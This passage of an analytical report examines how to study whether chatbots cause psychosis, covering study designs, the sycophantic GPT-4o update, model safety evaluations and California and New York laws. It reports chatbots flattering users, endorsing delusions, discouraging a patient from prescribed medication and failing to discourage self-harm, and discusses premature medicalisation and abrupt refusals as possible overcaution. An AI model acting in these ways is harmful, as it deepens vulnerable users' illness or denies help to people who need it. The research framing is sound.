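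Researchers could answer most of these questions without reading the conversations. The developer could calculate a few numbers for each consenting user, such as weekly hours of use, night-time use and how often the chatbot endorsed an implausible belief. It would send them to a secure research centre under a code, and the health service would send diagnoses and dates under the same code. A separate body would keep the list that connects codes to names. Morrin and colleagues recommend separating identifiers in this way, along with strict access controls. The main drawback is that outsiders would have to trust the developer's calculations, so an independent team should check a sample against the original conversations.

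A linked study could show whether illness is more common among heavy users and whether the risk rises with the amount of use. It could not by itself show that chatbots caused the difference, because heavy users may have other reasons for falling ill. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who slept about five hours over six nights and had long, intense conversations with GPT-4o before his partner and a friend took him to hospital. A linked database would show a healthy man who became ill after a burst of heavy chatbot use. But he had taken several drugs at a recreational event before the burst began, and the doctors who described the case thought the drugs were the more likely cause.

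The same case suggests a harm that a count of new diagnoses would miss. The chatbot discouraged the man from taking the antipsychotic the hospital had prescribed, and he cited its advice when he refused the drug. A chatbot that never made anyone ill could still prolong illness by delaying treatment. Researchers could look for this by comparing the time from first symptoms to first prescription in heavy chatbot users and other patients.

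### Did the illness or the heavy use come first?

People who are becoming psychotic or manic often sleep badly, withdraw from friends and look for explanations of strange experiences. A chatbot is available all night and will discuss almost anything, so early illness could easily lead to heavy use. This reverse causation would produce a strong link between chatbot use and psychosis even if chatbots harmed nobody.

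*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) examines how people's risk of psychosis relates to the way they use AI. A survey that asks about symptoms and chatbot use on the same day can show whether people at higher risk use chatbots more, but not whether the symptoms or the chatbot use came first.

Drug safety researchers often compare people with themselves. In a self-controlled case series, they study only people who had the illness and check whether it occurred more often during periods of exposure than at other times in the same person's life. *Core Concepts*, a guide to these methods, explains that researchers first developed the design to study adverse events after vaccination. Because each person is their own comparison, stable characteristics such as genes, sex and childhood history cannot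 distort the result, even if unmeasured. The design also needs no healthy volunteers, so a chatbot study could start with patients willing to share their chat logs.

Suppose researchers collect a year of logs from each of 100 patients admitted to hospital with psychosis. Each patient used a chatbot heavily in 8 weeks of that year and less in the other 44. If 30 of the admissions fell in the heavy weeks, the group had 3.75 admissions per heavy week and 1.6 per other week. The rate ratio is 2.4, which looks like good evidence of harm.

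But patients often have symptoms long before they reach a hospital. Suppose that in 15 of those 30 cases, relatives recall that the strange ideas began before the heavy use. If the researchers date each illness from its first symptom, only 15 cases begin in weeks of heavy use and 85 begin in other weeks. The ratio falls to 0.97, and the apparent effect disappears. The chatbot did not start the illness in those 15 people, though it might still have made their symptoms worse.

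*Risk of herpes zoster after exposure to varicella*, a British study of shingles, sets out the assumptions behind the design, and psychosis fits none of them well. One assumption is that a first event does not change the chance of a second, but people who have had one episode of psychosis are more likely to have another. Researchers can avoid this problem by counting only first episodes. Another assumption is that the event does not end the period of observation, so the simple version of the method does not suit deaths by suicide.

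The hardest assumption to meet is that the illness does not change later exposure. Psychosis can increase chatbot use, and treatment can stop it, as when the man in the case report agreed to a care plan that banned ChatGPT. The shingles study dealt with a similar problem by excluding the period just before each exposure from the comparison. *Postmarketing active surveillance of myocarditis and pericarditis following vaccination*, an Italian study of COVID-19 vaccines, used a version of the method adapted for events that change later exposure. These remedies work best when an illness has a clear start date. Early symptoms of psychosis can last for more than a year, so researchers cannot confidently choose how many months to exclude.

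### Following patients in early-psychosis clinics

A study of relapse at early-psychosis clinics would need far fewer participants than a study of first episodes, because relapse is much more common. If 30% of patients normally relapsed within a year and heavy chatbot use raised this to 45%, about 160 patients in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Staff could ask about chatbot use at the first appointment and record symptoms, sleep, drug use and medication at every visit, so they would know the order of events.

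Clinicians could begin collecting this information now. Augustin and colleagues recommend asking patients how long and how intensively they use chatbots, whether they have told a chatbot beliefs they have hidden from other people, and whether overnight use has disturbed their sleep. Bergson and colleagues, who ran the Vanderbilt study, call for prospective studies that include chat logs.

Such a cohort could provide fairly good evidence about people who are already ill, but little about previously healthy users, because they have not yet come to a clinic. Patients who use chatbots heavily may also be lonelier or less willing to take medication than other patients, and researchers could adjust for these differences only if they had measured them.

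Studies also lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Only 439 answered, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers applied a statistical correction for the missing participants, but no correction is certain to account for people who left because they fell ill. Health registers would help because they can record an admission even if the patient has stopped answering surveys. The sample was a reasonable size for studying wellbeing, which was the study's aim, but it was too small to measure how often psychosis occurs. At the ordinary rate, a group of 1,182 people would have about one first episode every three years.

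### What the changes to GPT-4o can show

When a developer changes its chatbot for everyone on a known date, the change is a natural experiment, because users did not choose it and early illness cannot have caused it. Researchers can look for a jump in psychiatric illness afterward.

The best-known example began on 24 April 2025, when OpenAI began releasing a GPT-4o update that turned out to be much more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release the next day. It changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the effect, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

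Most users therefore had the new version for about four days, which is very little time to study an illness that develops over weeks. If 100 million people in one country were using ChatGPT, they would normally have about 296 first episodes in four days. An update that increased that by 50% would add 148, which researchers would easily detect if they knew exactly when each illness began. But if those patients reached a doctor at various times over the next six months, they would be mixed in with about 13,500 others, and an increase of only 1% is too small to separate from chance.

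Events that people report at once, such as calls to crisis lines or emergency visits for suicidal thoughts, would be easier to study over such a short period. Even then, the study would compare a very sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the update, so the days before 24 April are not a baseline without sycophancy.

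The hospital records offer weaker evidence about GPT-4o. Bergson and colleagues point out that doctors documented 24 of the 28 Vanderbilt cases after the model's release in May 2024, but say their study design cannot establish cause. About 57% of the study period came after the release, so about 16 of the 28 cases would have fallen there if the rate had stayed constant. Growth in the number of chatbot users and in doctors' awareness of the problem could account for the other eight.

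Researchers could study a longer period around the later withdrawal of GPT-4o. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5, but brought it back after some subscribers complained. It retired the model on 13 February 2026, when 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to OpenAI (2026). If that was about 800,000 people, 216 of them would normally have a first episode each year. With health records for all of them from the year before and the year after the withdrawal, researchers could detect a 50% difference in the number of first episodes.

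They would have trouble explaining it, because people who kept choosing an old model for its warmth were not typical users, and losing it may have hurt some of them. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened after 19 changes to chatbots and AI companions, such as shutdowns, new limits and replaced models. The researchers collected 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit forums about these products, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used a statistical model to project the earlier trend forward, with three other forums to account for wider shifts in mood, and estimated how far the posts departed from that projection.

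On average, when a change to a chatbot took effect, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 12%, though the uncertainty interval for suicidal thoughts also included the possibility of no change. Suicidal expression rose more after changes that took away something users relied on for their relationship with the chatbot than after other changes. By that standard, Do and colleagues classed the removal of GPT-4o as a serious break for users and the sycophantic update as a mild one.

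These results are based on posts rather than diagnoses, and distressed users may have posted more after a change. Do and colleagues also generally included an event only if users had complained about it or had lost access, so the sample over-represents changes that upset people. Even so, the study shows why the retirement of GPT-4o is a poor test of sycophancy's effects. Some users may have become healthier without the flattery while others grieved for a companion, so the total could stay the same.

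When people start using a chatbot at different times, researchers can compare how those who start using it change with how those who don't use it change (a method called difference-in-differences). The result depends on who is in the comparison group. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used this method on Reddit users and found that people who used AI companions began posting more often than one comparison group but not significantly more than another. A study of psychosis should use several comparison groups, and readers should be wary of an effect that appears with only one.

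Outsiders also need to know when models change. By May 2025, OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o that focused on personality and helpfulness. It did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, but it has since promised to announce even subtle updates. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes several changes made close together in 2025, including a new model, tighter restrictions to protect users' mental health and a plan to relax them. When a developer changes several things within a few months, researchers cannot attribute a fall in illness to any one of them.

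### Randomised tests

Random assignment removes both reverse causation and confounding, because people who are already becoming ill are equally likely to end up in either group. Researchers have run several randomized experiments with chatbots, but none large enough to detect an effect on psychosis.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral chatbot, a chatbot that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), although they spent no less time with others. In a separate experiment, 54.6% of participants preferred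 the sycophantic chatbot after trying all three.

This is good evidence that sycophancy alone can change how people feel about their relationships, but it does not show whether sycophancy causes illness. The 1,364 participants contributed about 79 person-years, in which only 0.02 first episodes would be expected. The chatbots also kept no record of earlier conversations, whereas many people who became delusional had been building on the same ideas for weeks. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks, but it too examined social health, not psychiatric illness.

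Small experiments could still test the steps that may lead to illness. Morrin and colleagues suggest measuring, after a conversation, how strongly people hold a belief, whether they would still consider evidence against it, how much they want to keep chatting and how well they sleep that night. A few hundred participants might be enough. But nobody knows how well these measures predict psychosis. Drug regulators faced the same problem when antidepressant trials recorded suicidal thoughts but no suicides.

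Østergaard, who led the Danish study of patient notes, wants research that includes clinical case reports, interviews with patients, and experiments. In Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he says he is "quite certain" that chatbots can cause delusions but that his opinion is no substitute for testing. The research he proposes would reveal a great deal about how delusions develop, but not how often chatbots cause them, which would require a large population and a comparison group.

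Developers could run a trial large enough to measure how often chatbots cause psychiatric harm. OpenAI already tests new models on a small share of its users before release and compares the results with those for the existing model. The tests before the April 2025 update measured ratings, preferences and usage but not health, and the sycophantic version did well because users liked it.

A developer with a less sycophantic model could release it to a randomly chosen half of its users six months before the rest. With 1.2 billion users, each half would contribute 300 million person-years. If researchers had consent and health records for only 2% of users, they would have 6 million person-years per group, about enough to detect a 10% difference in first episodes.

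It would be wrong to give people a chatbot that researchers expect to harm them, but in this design everyone starts with the model they already have, and half get a probably safer one early. An independent committee should watch the results and end the trial if one group is clearly doing worse. If the developer has strong evidence beforehand that the old model is dangerous, it should replace that model for everyone at once, even though nobody will then learn the exact size of the effect.

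Such a trial would have its own limitations. Some people who dislike the new model would switch to a competitor, which would make the groups more alike and the effect look smaller. Researchers should still count them in their assigned group, because people who leave may differ from those who stay. The trial would also only compare one design with another. To measure the effect of using a chatbot at all, researchers would need a group that used none, and few people would now agree to that for a year.

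### The minimum dataset

The study designs all depend on a fairly short list of data, much of which already exists in separate places. Developers hold most of the exposure data, and whether the law should make them share it is a separate question.

| Item | Holder | Current availability |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users by age, sex and country | Developers | Some publish total users; outsiders lack consistent breakdowns |
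| Each user's hours, longest sessions and night-time use | Developers | Outside researchers mostly rely on logs that users donate |
| Which model version each user had, and when | Developers | Main release dates are public; individual histories and some smaller updates are not |
| How often the chatbot endorsed implausible beliefs | Developers, and users who keep their logs | Small donated samples and developers' own analyses |
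| Use of other companies' chatbots | Users | Surveys only |
| Diagnoses, admissions and prescriptions, with dates | Health services and national registers | Open to approved researchers in some countries, but not routinely linked to chatbot use |
| Date of the first symptoms | Patients, relatives and early-psychosis clinics | Specialist studies collect it; ordinary records often lack it |
| Chatbot use before and during the illness | Patients and clinicians | Not routine in the Danish or Vanderbilt records |
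| Earlier illness, drug use, sleep loss and recent bereavement | Health services, patients and relatives | Partial; records capture diagnoses better than sleep or grief |
| Deaths, including suicides | National death registers | Available after a delay, without information on chatbot use |
| The same health data for similar people who use chatbots little or not at all | Health services and survey researchers | Health data exist, but usually without a record of who uses chatbots |
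| Consent, and a secure key that links the records | Users and an independent body | No routine system |

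## Should chatbots be changed for everyone, or only for users at risk?

Collecting these data would take years, and in the meantime developers have to decide how a chatbot should respond to someone who may be losing touch with reality. They can change the chatbot for every user, or try to identify the users at risk and change it only for them. Television regulators faced a similar choice in the 1990s, when they learned that flashing images could cause seizures in a few viewers.

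### Flashing images: a universal limit that worked

On 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which an explosion filled the screen with red and blue light that flashed 12 times a second for about four seconds. The broadcast sent 685 children to hospital, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024). An estimated 1 in 4,000 people have photosensitive epilepsy, which means flashing lights or bold patterns can trigger a seizure. Doctors rarely screen for it, so many people do not know they have it. *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings* reports that 76% of the cases after the broadcast were first seizures. A warning to people with a diagnosis would therefore have missed about three-quarters of the victims.

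Britain had already limited flashing images after a 1993 noodle advertisement caused seizures in at least three people. Japan adopted its own limits after the *Pokémon* episode, and similar rules spread to other countries' broadcasters and to the web. In *Understanding SC 2.3.1 Three Flashes or Below Threshold (Level A)*, the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, allows nothing on a page to flash more than three times in any one second unless the flashes are dim or small. A change in brightness counts as a flash only if it is at least 10% of the screen's maximum. Saturated red has a separate test because people are more sensitive to it.

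*Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures attributed to television fell in Japan after the rules came in. Other things may have contributed, but the limits probably had a large effect. Jordan and Vanderheiden cite a model of the 2001 British rules, which estimated that if programmes kept to the rules, only 0.1% of the people who would react to the most provocative flicker on a 60-inch television would still be at risk.

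The limit worked because researchers could reproduce the trigger in a laboratory and express it as a threshold. A machine can therefore check a programme before broadcast without knowing anything about the viewers. The rule also places little burden on other people, since a film-maker can slow, dim or shrink an explosion without spoiling the story. The web standard replaced a stricter rule that had banned even a single pixel from flashing between 3 and 50 times a second. British broadcasters may exceed the limits if they have a good editorial reason and warn viewers first, as Epilepsy Action's *Creating accessible visual content for people with epilepsy* explains.

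Harding and Takahashi (2004), in *Regulations*, considered whether to protect only photosensitive viewers and suggested both limiting flashing for everyone and giving those viewers extra protection. Some companies now offer settings for people at risk. Apple, for example, has let users dim flashing lights on its devices since 2023. But such a setting helps only people who know they need it, and an off switch can't replace the general limit because a seizure can start before the viewer reaches the switch.

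Chatbots meet only some of these conditions. Agreement with a user's delusions is the most likely trigger, but nobody knows how much of it, over how many days, makes a person ill. Harmful sentences are also harder to detect than flashes in a television programme, which a machine can count, because the harm depends on who reads them. "Your colleagues may be talking about you" could help someone who is being bullied and frighten someone with paranoia. A broadcaster can check a finished programme, but a chatbot writes new text for every user, so its developer can test only samples. Changing chatbots for everyone would probably take little away from other users, since few of them want to be told that they are prophets.

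### The arithmetic of finding users in crisis

The alternative is to look for the users in danger. Suppose OpenAI's figure is exactly right, so 0.07% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or 840,000 people, are in crisis. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the people in crisis (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves alone 99% of everyone else (its specificity).

The detector would correctly flag 756,000 people in crisis and miss 84,000. It would also wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,199 million users, or about 12 million people. Only about 6% of the 12.7 million flags would be right, even though the detector is fairly accurate, because people who are not in crisis outnumber those who are by more than 1,400 to 1.

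The result depends mostly on the rate of mistakes among ordinary users:

| Ordinary users flagged by mistake | Wrong flags a week | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 12 million | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 million | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 120,000 | 86% |

OpenAI's system presumably wrongly flags far fewer than 1 in 100 users, because it flagged only 0.07% of users in total. But a company that wants to catch more people in crisis usually has to accept more wrong flags. Some developers of mental health chatbots choose to do this. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies of such products and describes one chatbot, Clare R, whose filter is designed to flag too much so that people can review the results.

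Human review is much harder for a product of ChatGPT's size. If each of the 12.7 million flags took five minutes to check, the company would need about 27,000 full-time reviewers. A second automated check would be cheaper. If it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, about 85% of the flags confirmed by both checks would be right, although together they would miss 160,000 people in crisis. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, both could wrongly flag a novelist's dialogue for a paranoid character.

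Wrong flags also add up over time. If each ordinary user had an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag every week, about 41% would get at least one in a year. More likely, the detector would keep flagging the same people, such as novelists, psychiatry students and members of unusual religions.

### How much does a wrong flag cost?

A developer can accept many wrong flags if each one does little harm. Suppose responding to a flag does B units of good for a person in crisis and C units of harm to someone flagged by mistake, and p is the share of flags that are right. The response does more good than harm if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. When p is 6%, B has to be more than about 16 times C.

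A gentler, more sceptical reply easily passes this test. The novelist gets a slightly cautious answer and rephrases the request, while someone who is becoming psychotic may avoid hours of a chatbot agreeing with them. Calling the police fails the test because it would send officers to about 12 million people a week who were not in crisis, and even a justified visit could end badly if the person already believed that the authorities were watching. If a mistaken visit did half as much harm as a justified one did good, at least a third of the flags would have to be correct to avoid doing more harm than good overall. A company should therefore have much stronger evidence before it calls the police, such as a specific threat that a trained person has read in context.

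The same reasoning helps to decide when a safeguard should apply to everyone. Giving the gentler reply to all users, instead of only flagged ones, would reach the 84,000 people in crisis whom the detector missed, but it would also affect almost 1.2 billion others. This would be justified only if the benefit to a person in crisis were more than 14,000 times the harm to an ordinary user.

That ratio matters only if ordinary users lose something. A chatbot that stops endorsing false beliefs gives most people better answers. Some would still miss the flattery, but Ibrahim and colleagues' trial suggests that they might be slightly better off without it. Developers should therefore reduce sycophancy for everyone, and limit measures that take away something, such as privacy or access, to users detected as being at risk.

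### What developers do

Developers already combine both kinds of measure:

| Safeguard | Who receives it | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Training against flattery and endorsing delusions | Everyone | A harmless idea gets a cooler response |
| Break reminders | Anyone in a long session | A brief interruption |
| Routing to a safer model | Users whose messages seem sensitive | A more cautious answer |
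| Crisis-line details | Users who seem to be in distress | An unnecessary phone number |
| Age prediction | Users who seem to be under 18 | An adult loses some features or has to prove their age |
| Alert to a trusted contact | Users who named someone in advance and now seem to be in danger | A friend or relative receives private and perhaps false information |
| Referral to the police | Users who seem to pose an immediate danger | An unexpected visit from officers |

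OpenAI described the first four in October 2025 and began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. In August 2025, it had said that it might report threats against others to the police after human review, but that it was not reporting self-harm cases, to protect users' privacy. In September 2025, it announced an exception for under-18s with suicidal thoughts. It would try to reach their parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities when harm seemed imminent.

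OpenAI estimates that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory replies in real conversations by 65% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, 65% for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% for emotional reliance on the chatbot. A reply was unsatisfactory if it did not fully meet the company's guidelines, which it wrote with advice from clinicians. The estimates measure changes in the chatbot's replies, not in how many people became ill.

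The results also depend on the test. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders found that 92% of the new model's replies met the guidelines, compared with 27% for the version released in August. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found only 39% fewer undesired replies. Any two clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies. If it chose some because the August version had answered them badly, the improvement would look larger than it was.

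### Tests with single messages

Shortly before the update, independent researchers had tested ChatGPT in a study published in *JAMA Psychiatry* and summarised in Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026). Elaine Shen and colleagues wrote 79 messages with signs of psychosis, such as suspicion, grandiosity or disorganised thinking, and 79 similar messages without them. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent all the messages to the free version of ChatGPT, to GPT-4o and to GPT-5, then the default for paying users. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

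Every version did much worse on the psychotic messages. With the free version, the odds of a less appropriate rating were 43 times as high for psychotic messages as for ordinary ones, compared with 14 times for GPT-4o and 9 times for GPT-5, according to NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology*. A separate analysis comparing the three versions with one another put the figure for the free version at 26. PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* misstates this result, because odds are not probabilities. If 1% of replies to ordinary messages and 30% of replies to psychotic ones were inappropriate, the odds ratio would be about 42, but an inappropriate reply would be 30 times as likely.

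GPT-5 did better than the free version. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that GPT-5 did not differ statistically from GPT-4o, although OpenAI had presented it as safer. This fits OpenAI's finding that the August version of GPT-5 met the company's guidelines in only 27% of difficult conversations. The study tested only single messages, and it cannot show how well the October update worked.

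### Tests with long conversations

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real conversations instead. They took 589 excerpts, each up to about 20 messages long, from the chat logs of 18 users who had experienced delusions and psychological harm. They asked a newer model to reply to each user message, then had another AI model check the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion, declaring love for the user or discouraging self-harm.

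Among OpenAI's models, delusional features appeared in 32% of replies from GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% from GPT-4o and 16% from the newer GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 also discouraged harm in 63% of the relevant replies, compared with 25% in the original conversations. Newer or larger models from other companies were not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 formed a personal bond with the user in 27% of replies, twice the rate of the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5.

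The choice of conversations can also distort a comparison. Of the original replies, most of which GPT-4o had written, 86% had delusional features. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, 50% of its replies did. Moore and colleagues expected a drop because they had selected harmful conversations, though differences between the model they tested and the product people had used may also have contributed. It is therefore fairer to compare GPT-5.4 with the new GPT-4o replies than with the originals. The AI judge was about 78% accurate when checked against human ratings.

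When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate at which chatbots failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A developer that tests only short conversations could therefore overestimate how safe its chatbot is.

Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, found that the effect of a long conversation depends on the model. One of the researchers played Lee, a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The researchers used his 116-turn conversation with an earlier version of ChatGPT as the history for testing five models. Each model answered 12 test messages with no history, again after 50 turns and again after all 116, and answered four more messages only after the full history. Human raters who did not know which model had written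 a reply scored it from 0 to 3 for risky behaviour, such as adding to the delusion, and for safe behaviour, such as directing Lee to outside help.

| Model | Average risk score | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 2.12 with the full history, and Gemini's also rose. Claude and GPT-5.2 became safer as the conversation got longer. Nicholls told 404 Media, in *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, that some companies' progress is evidence that better safeguards are technically feasible. This seems right, because Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro came out within a month of the two safer models, so their developers cannot blame the state of the technology.

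The improvement with longer conversations is less certain. Nicholls and colleagues used one invented story and usually collected only one reply to each message. In it, Lee's delusion becomes very obvious by the end, which may make it easier for a model to respond safely. In *DelusionEval*, which used more varied conversations from real people, even GPT-5.4 gave more delusional replies when it had a longer history. Most tests also use the interface for software developers, but *LLM Spirals of Delusion* points out that people normally use an app, which may behave differently.

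### Can a chatbot be too quick to see illness?

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, in late 2025. The messages came from an invented user who starts with mildly strange experiences, sleeps badly and gradually becomes psychotic. Four psychology students rated how far each reply treated the situation as a possible mental health problem.

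Four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the user's ideas at face value for the whole month. GPT-5.1 Instant first raised a mental health problem on day 7 and did so consistently from day 21, but it never suggested talking to the chatbot less. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the problem on day 3 and told the user to step away from the chatbot on 28 of the 30 days. Sterna and colleagues regard Claude Haiku 4.5's response as a failure too, and call it "premature medicalization".

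The test cannot show how often such early warnings would be wrong, because its only user becomes psychotic. A model that told everyone to see a psychiatrist would have given the earliest warning. To measure false alarms, researchers also need users who are tired, stressed or eccentric but stay well. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) goes some way towards this by simulating 30 people in pairs of conversations, with the same distress in both but a delusion in only one.

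*Lost in Delusion* also tests an instruction to check for delusional beliefs before each reply. *AI Psychosis* (2026), another simulation study, gave the chatbot a running score of how delusional the user's language was, which substantially reduced the drift towards delusion over the conversation. This measure is targeted, and its mistakes do little harm because the score changes only the chatbot's next reply and nobody else has to see it. But the users were simulated, so the study cannot show whether real people would become less convinced of their delusions or simply move to a more agreeable chatbot.

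### What the safeguards cost

To target 840,000 people in crisis, a developer still has to scan the conversations of all 1.2 billion users, much as British gambling operators monitor every account for signs of harm. Chat logs can be far more revealing than betting records, since people tell chatbots about their marriages, illnesses and crimes. The loss of privacy is small if the software adjusts a reply and then discards the risk score, but much greater if the company stores the score, lets employees read the conversation or alerts a relative. Users who fear such an alert may stop mentioning suicidal thoughts, and the detector would then miss some of the people who most need help.

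Refusing to talk can also do harm. Morrin and colleagues compare an abrupt refusal to a psychotherapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They cite evidence that patients whose therapy ends early tend to do worse, and that a lost connection can interrupt a crisis-line worker who is trying to calm a caller. This evidence does not prove that chatbot refusals are harmful, but developers should test them before assuming they are safe. In the test by Sterna and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.1 ended the conversation after the last and most disturbed message. Anthropic had introduced the feature that lets the model end conversations to protect the model, not the user.

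A chatbot can reject a user's delusion and still help the user. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 declined to present the simulation as real. It offered instead to help him write a letter telling them that his thoughts had become frightening and that he could not cope alone.

Broad refusals would affect many people who benefit from talking to a chatbot. Olisaeloka and colleagues cite a national American survey in which up to one in five adolescents and young adults had used AI for mental health advice. In some countries, up to 85% of people with a mental disorder receive no care, so a refusal may leave them with no one to talk to. Specialised chatbots are not yet a dependable alternative. Olisaeloka and colleagues found that most had poorly developed procedures for referring users in crisis and some had missed suicidal thoughts.

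The bluntest targeted measure would be to bar people with a serious mental illness from using chatbots. This would punish many people for a risk that most of them may never face, and deprive them of benefits such as the constructive uses recorded in the Danish patient notes. It would also miss many of the people in danger. People in a first episode of psychosis, like most of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, would probably have had no such diagnosis when they started using a chatbot. People who did have a diagnosis would have a strong reason to hide it, even from a chatbot that could have used it to respond more carefully.

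Voluntary settings would avoid much of this unfairness. While well, someone with bipolar disorder could choose to block the chatbot after midnight and name a sister for it to alert if their messages became manic. The settings would have to be hard to cancel during an episode, when the person may feel better than ever. Like self-exclusion from gambling, they would protect only people who already know they are at risk, so the chatbot's ordinary replies would still have to be safe for everyone else.

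## What does the law already require of chatbot developers?

Developers voluntarily adopted many of their safeguards for users in crisis, but several American states now require some of them. The new laws deal mainly with suicide and harm to children, so they give much less protection to an adult who is becoming delusional or manic. People who believe a chatbot harmed them can also sue under older rules on defective products and negligence, and state attorneys general have begun to sue under consumer protection laws.

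### California: a crisis protocol for every user

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who offers a "companion chatbot" in the state, meaning an AI system that gives human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A chatbot can meet this definition even if its developer does not market it as a companion. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, expect the definition to cover some general-purpose chatbots. Bots used only for customer service or office work are exempt.

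Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must publish its details. The protocol must include referring users of any age who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. At-risk adults therefore get some protection without having to reveal a diagnosis. But the protocol does not have to cover delusions or mania. A man who felt better than ever and believed he was a prophet would not trigger it, even if he had stopped sleeping and given away his savings.

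From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in the state, and each week 0.15% of them, OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning, get one referral. The operator would report 780,000 referrals a year, which could have gone to the same 15,000 people every week or to 780,000 different people. The report may include only the items listed in the law, and the number of users is not one of them, so the office won't be able to calculate from the report what share of users received a referral.

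Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum award helps people whose losses are hard to measure in dollars, but anyone who sues must still show that the violation injured them. An operator that gives every required referral has not broken this law, even if its chatbot encourages a delusion.

### Adam's Law: treat users as children unless they are adults

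SB 243 originally gave minors extra protection only if the operator knew they were minors, so operators had a reason not to ask. California changed this in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law requires operators to determine each user's age or treat everyone as a child. Eichen and Leong report that it takes effect on 1 January 2027, with most duties starting on 1 July.

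Operators that allow children to use their chatbots must assess the risk of severe psychological harm to them before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. They must also turn off long-term memory and push notifications by default. If an operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes the alert to parents as compulsory, but Eichen and Leong read the law as letting the operator choose between the two. Lecher also reports that the law sets time limits for minors and that OpenAI supported it.

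Independent auditors will check compliance. California's attorney general can obtain an audit report for cause but must keep it confidential, according to the news organisation CalMatters (2026). Certain public prosecutors can sue, and so can a child who suffers actual harm or the child's parents.

Adults could also benefit if an operator applied the children's rules to everyone. Turning off memory might help some of them, since chatbots in *DelusionEval* more often failed to discourage self-harm when they had more of the earlier conversation. But large developers have a commercial reason to check ages instead, because most adults would not want a child's version. Only SB 243 would then protect a 19-year-old in a first episode of psychosis.

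### New York: companions, but perhaps not ChatGPT

New York's first chatbot law took effect in November 2025. The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires anyone who offers an "AI companion" to have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. Like SB 243, it covers adults.

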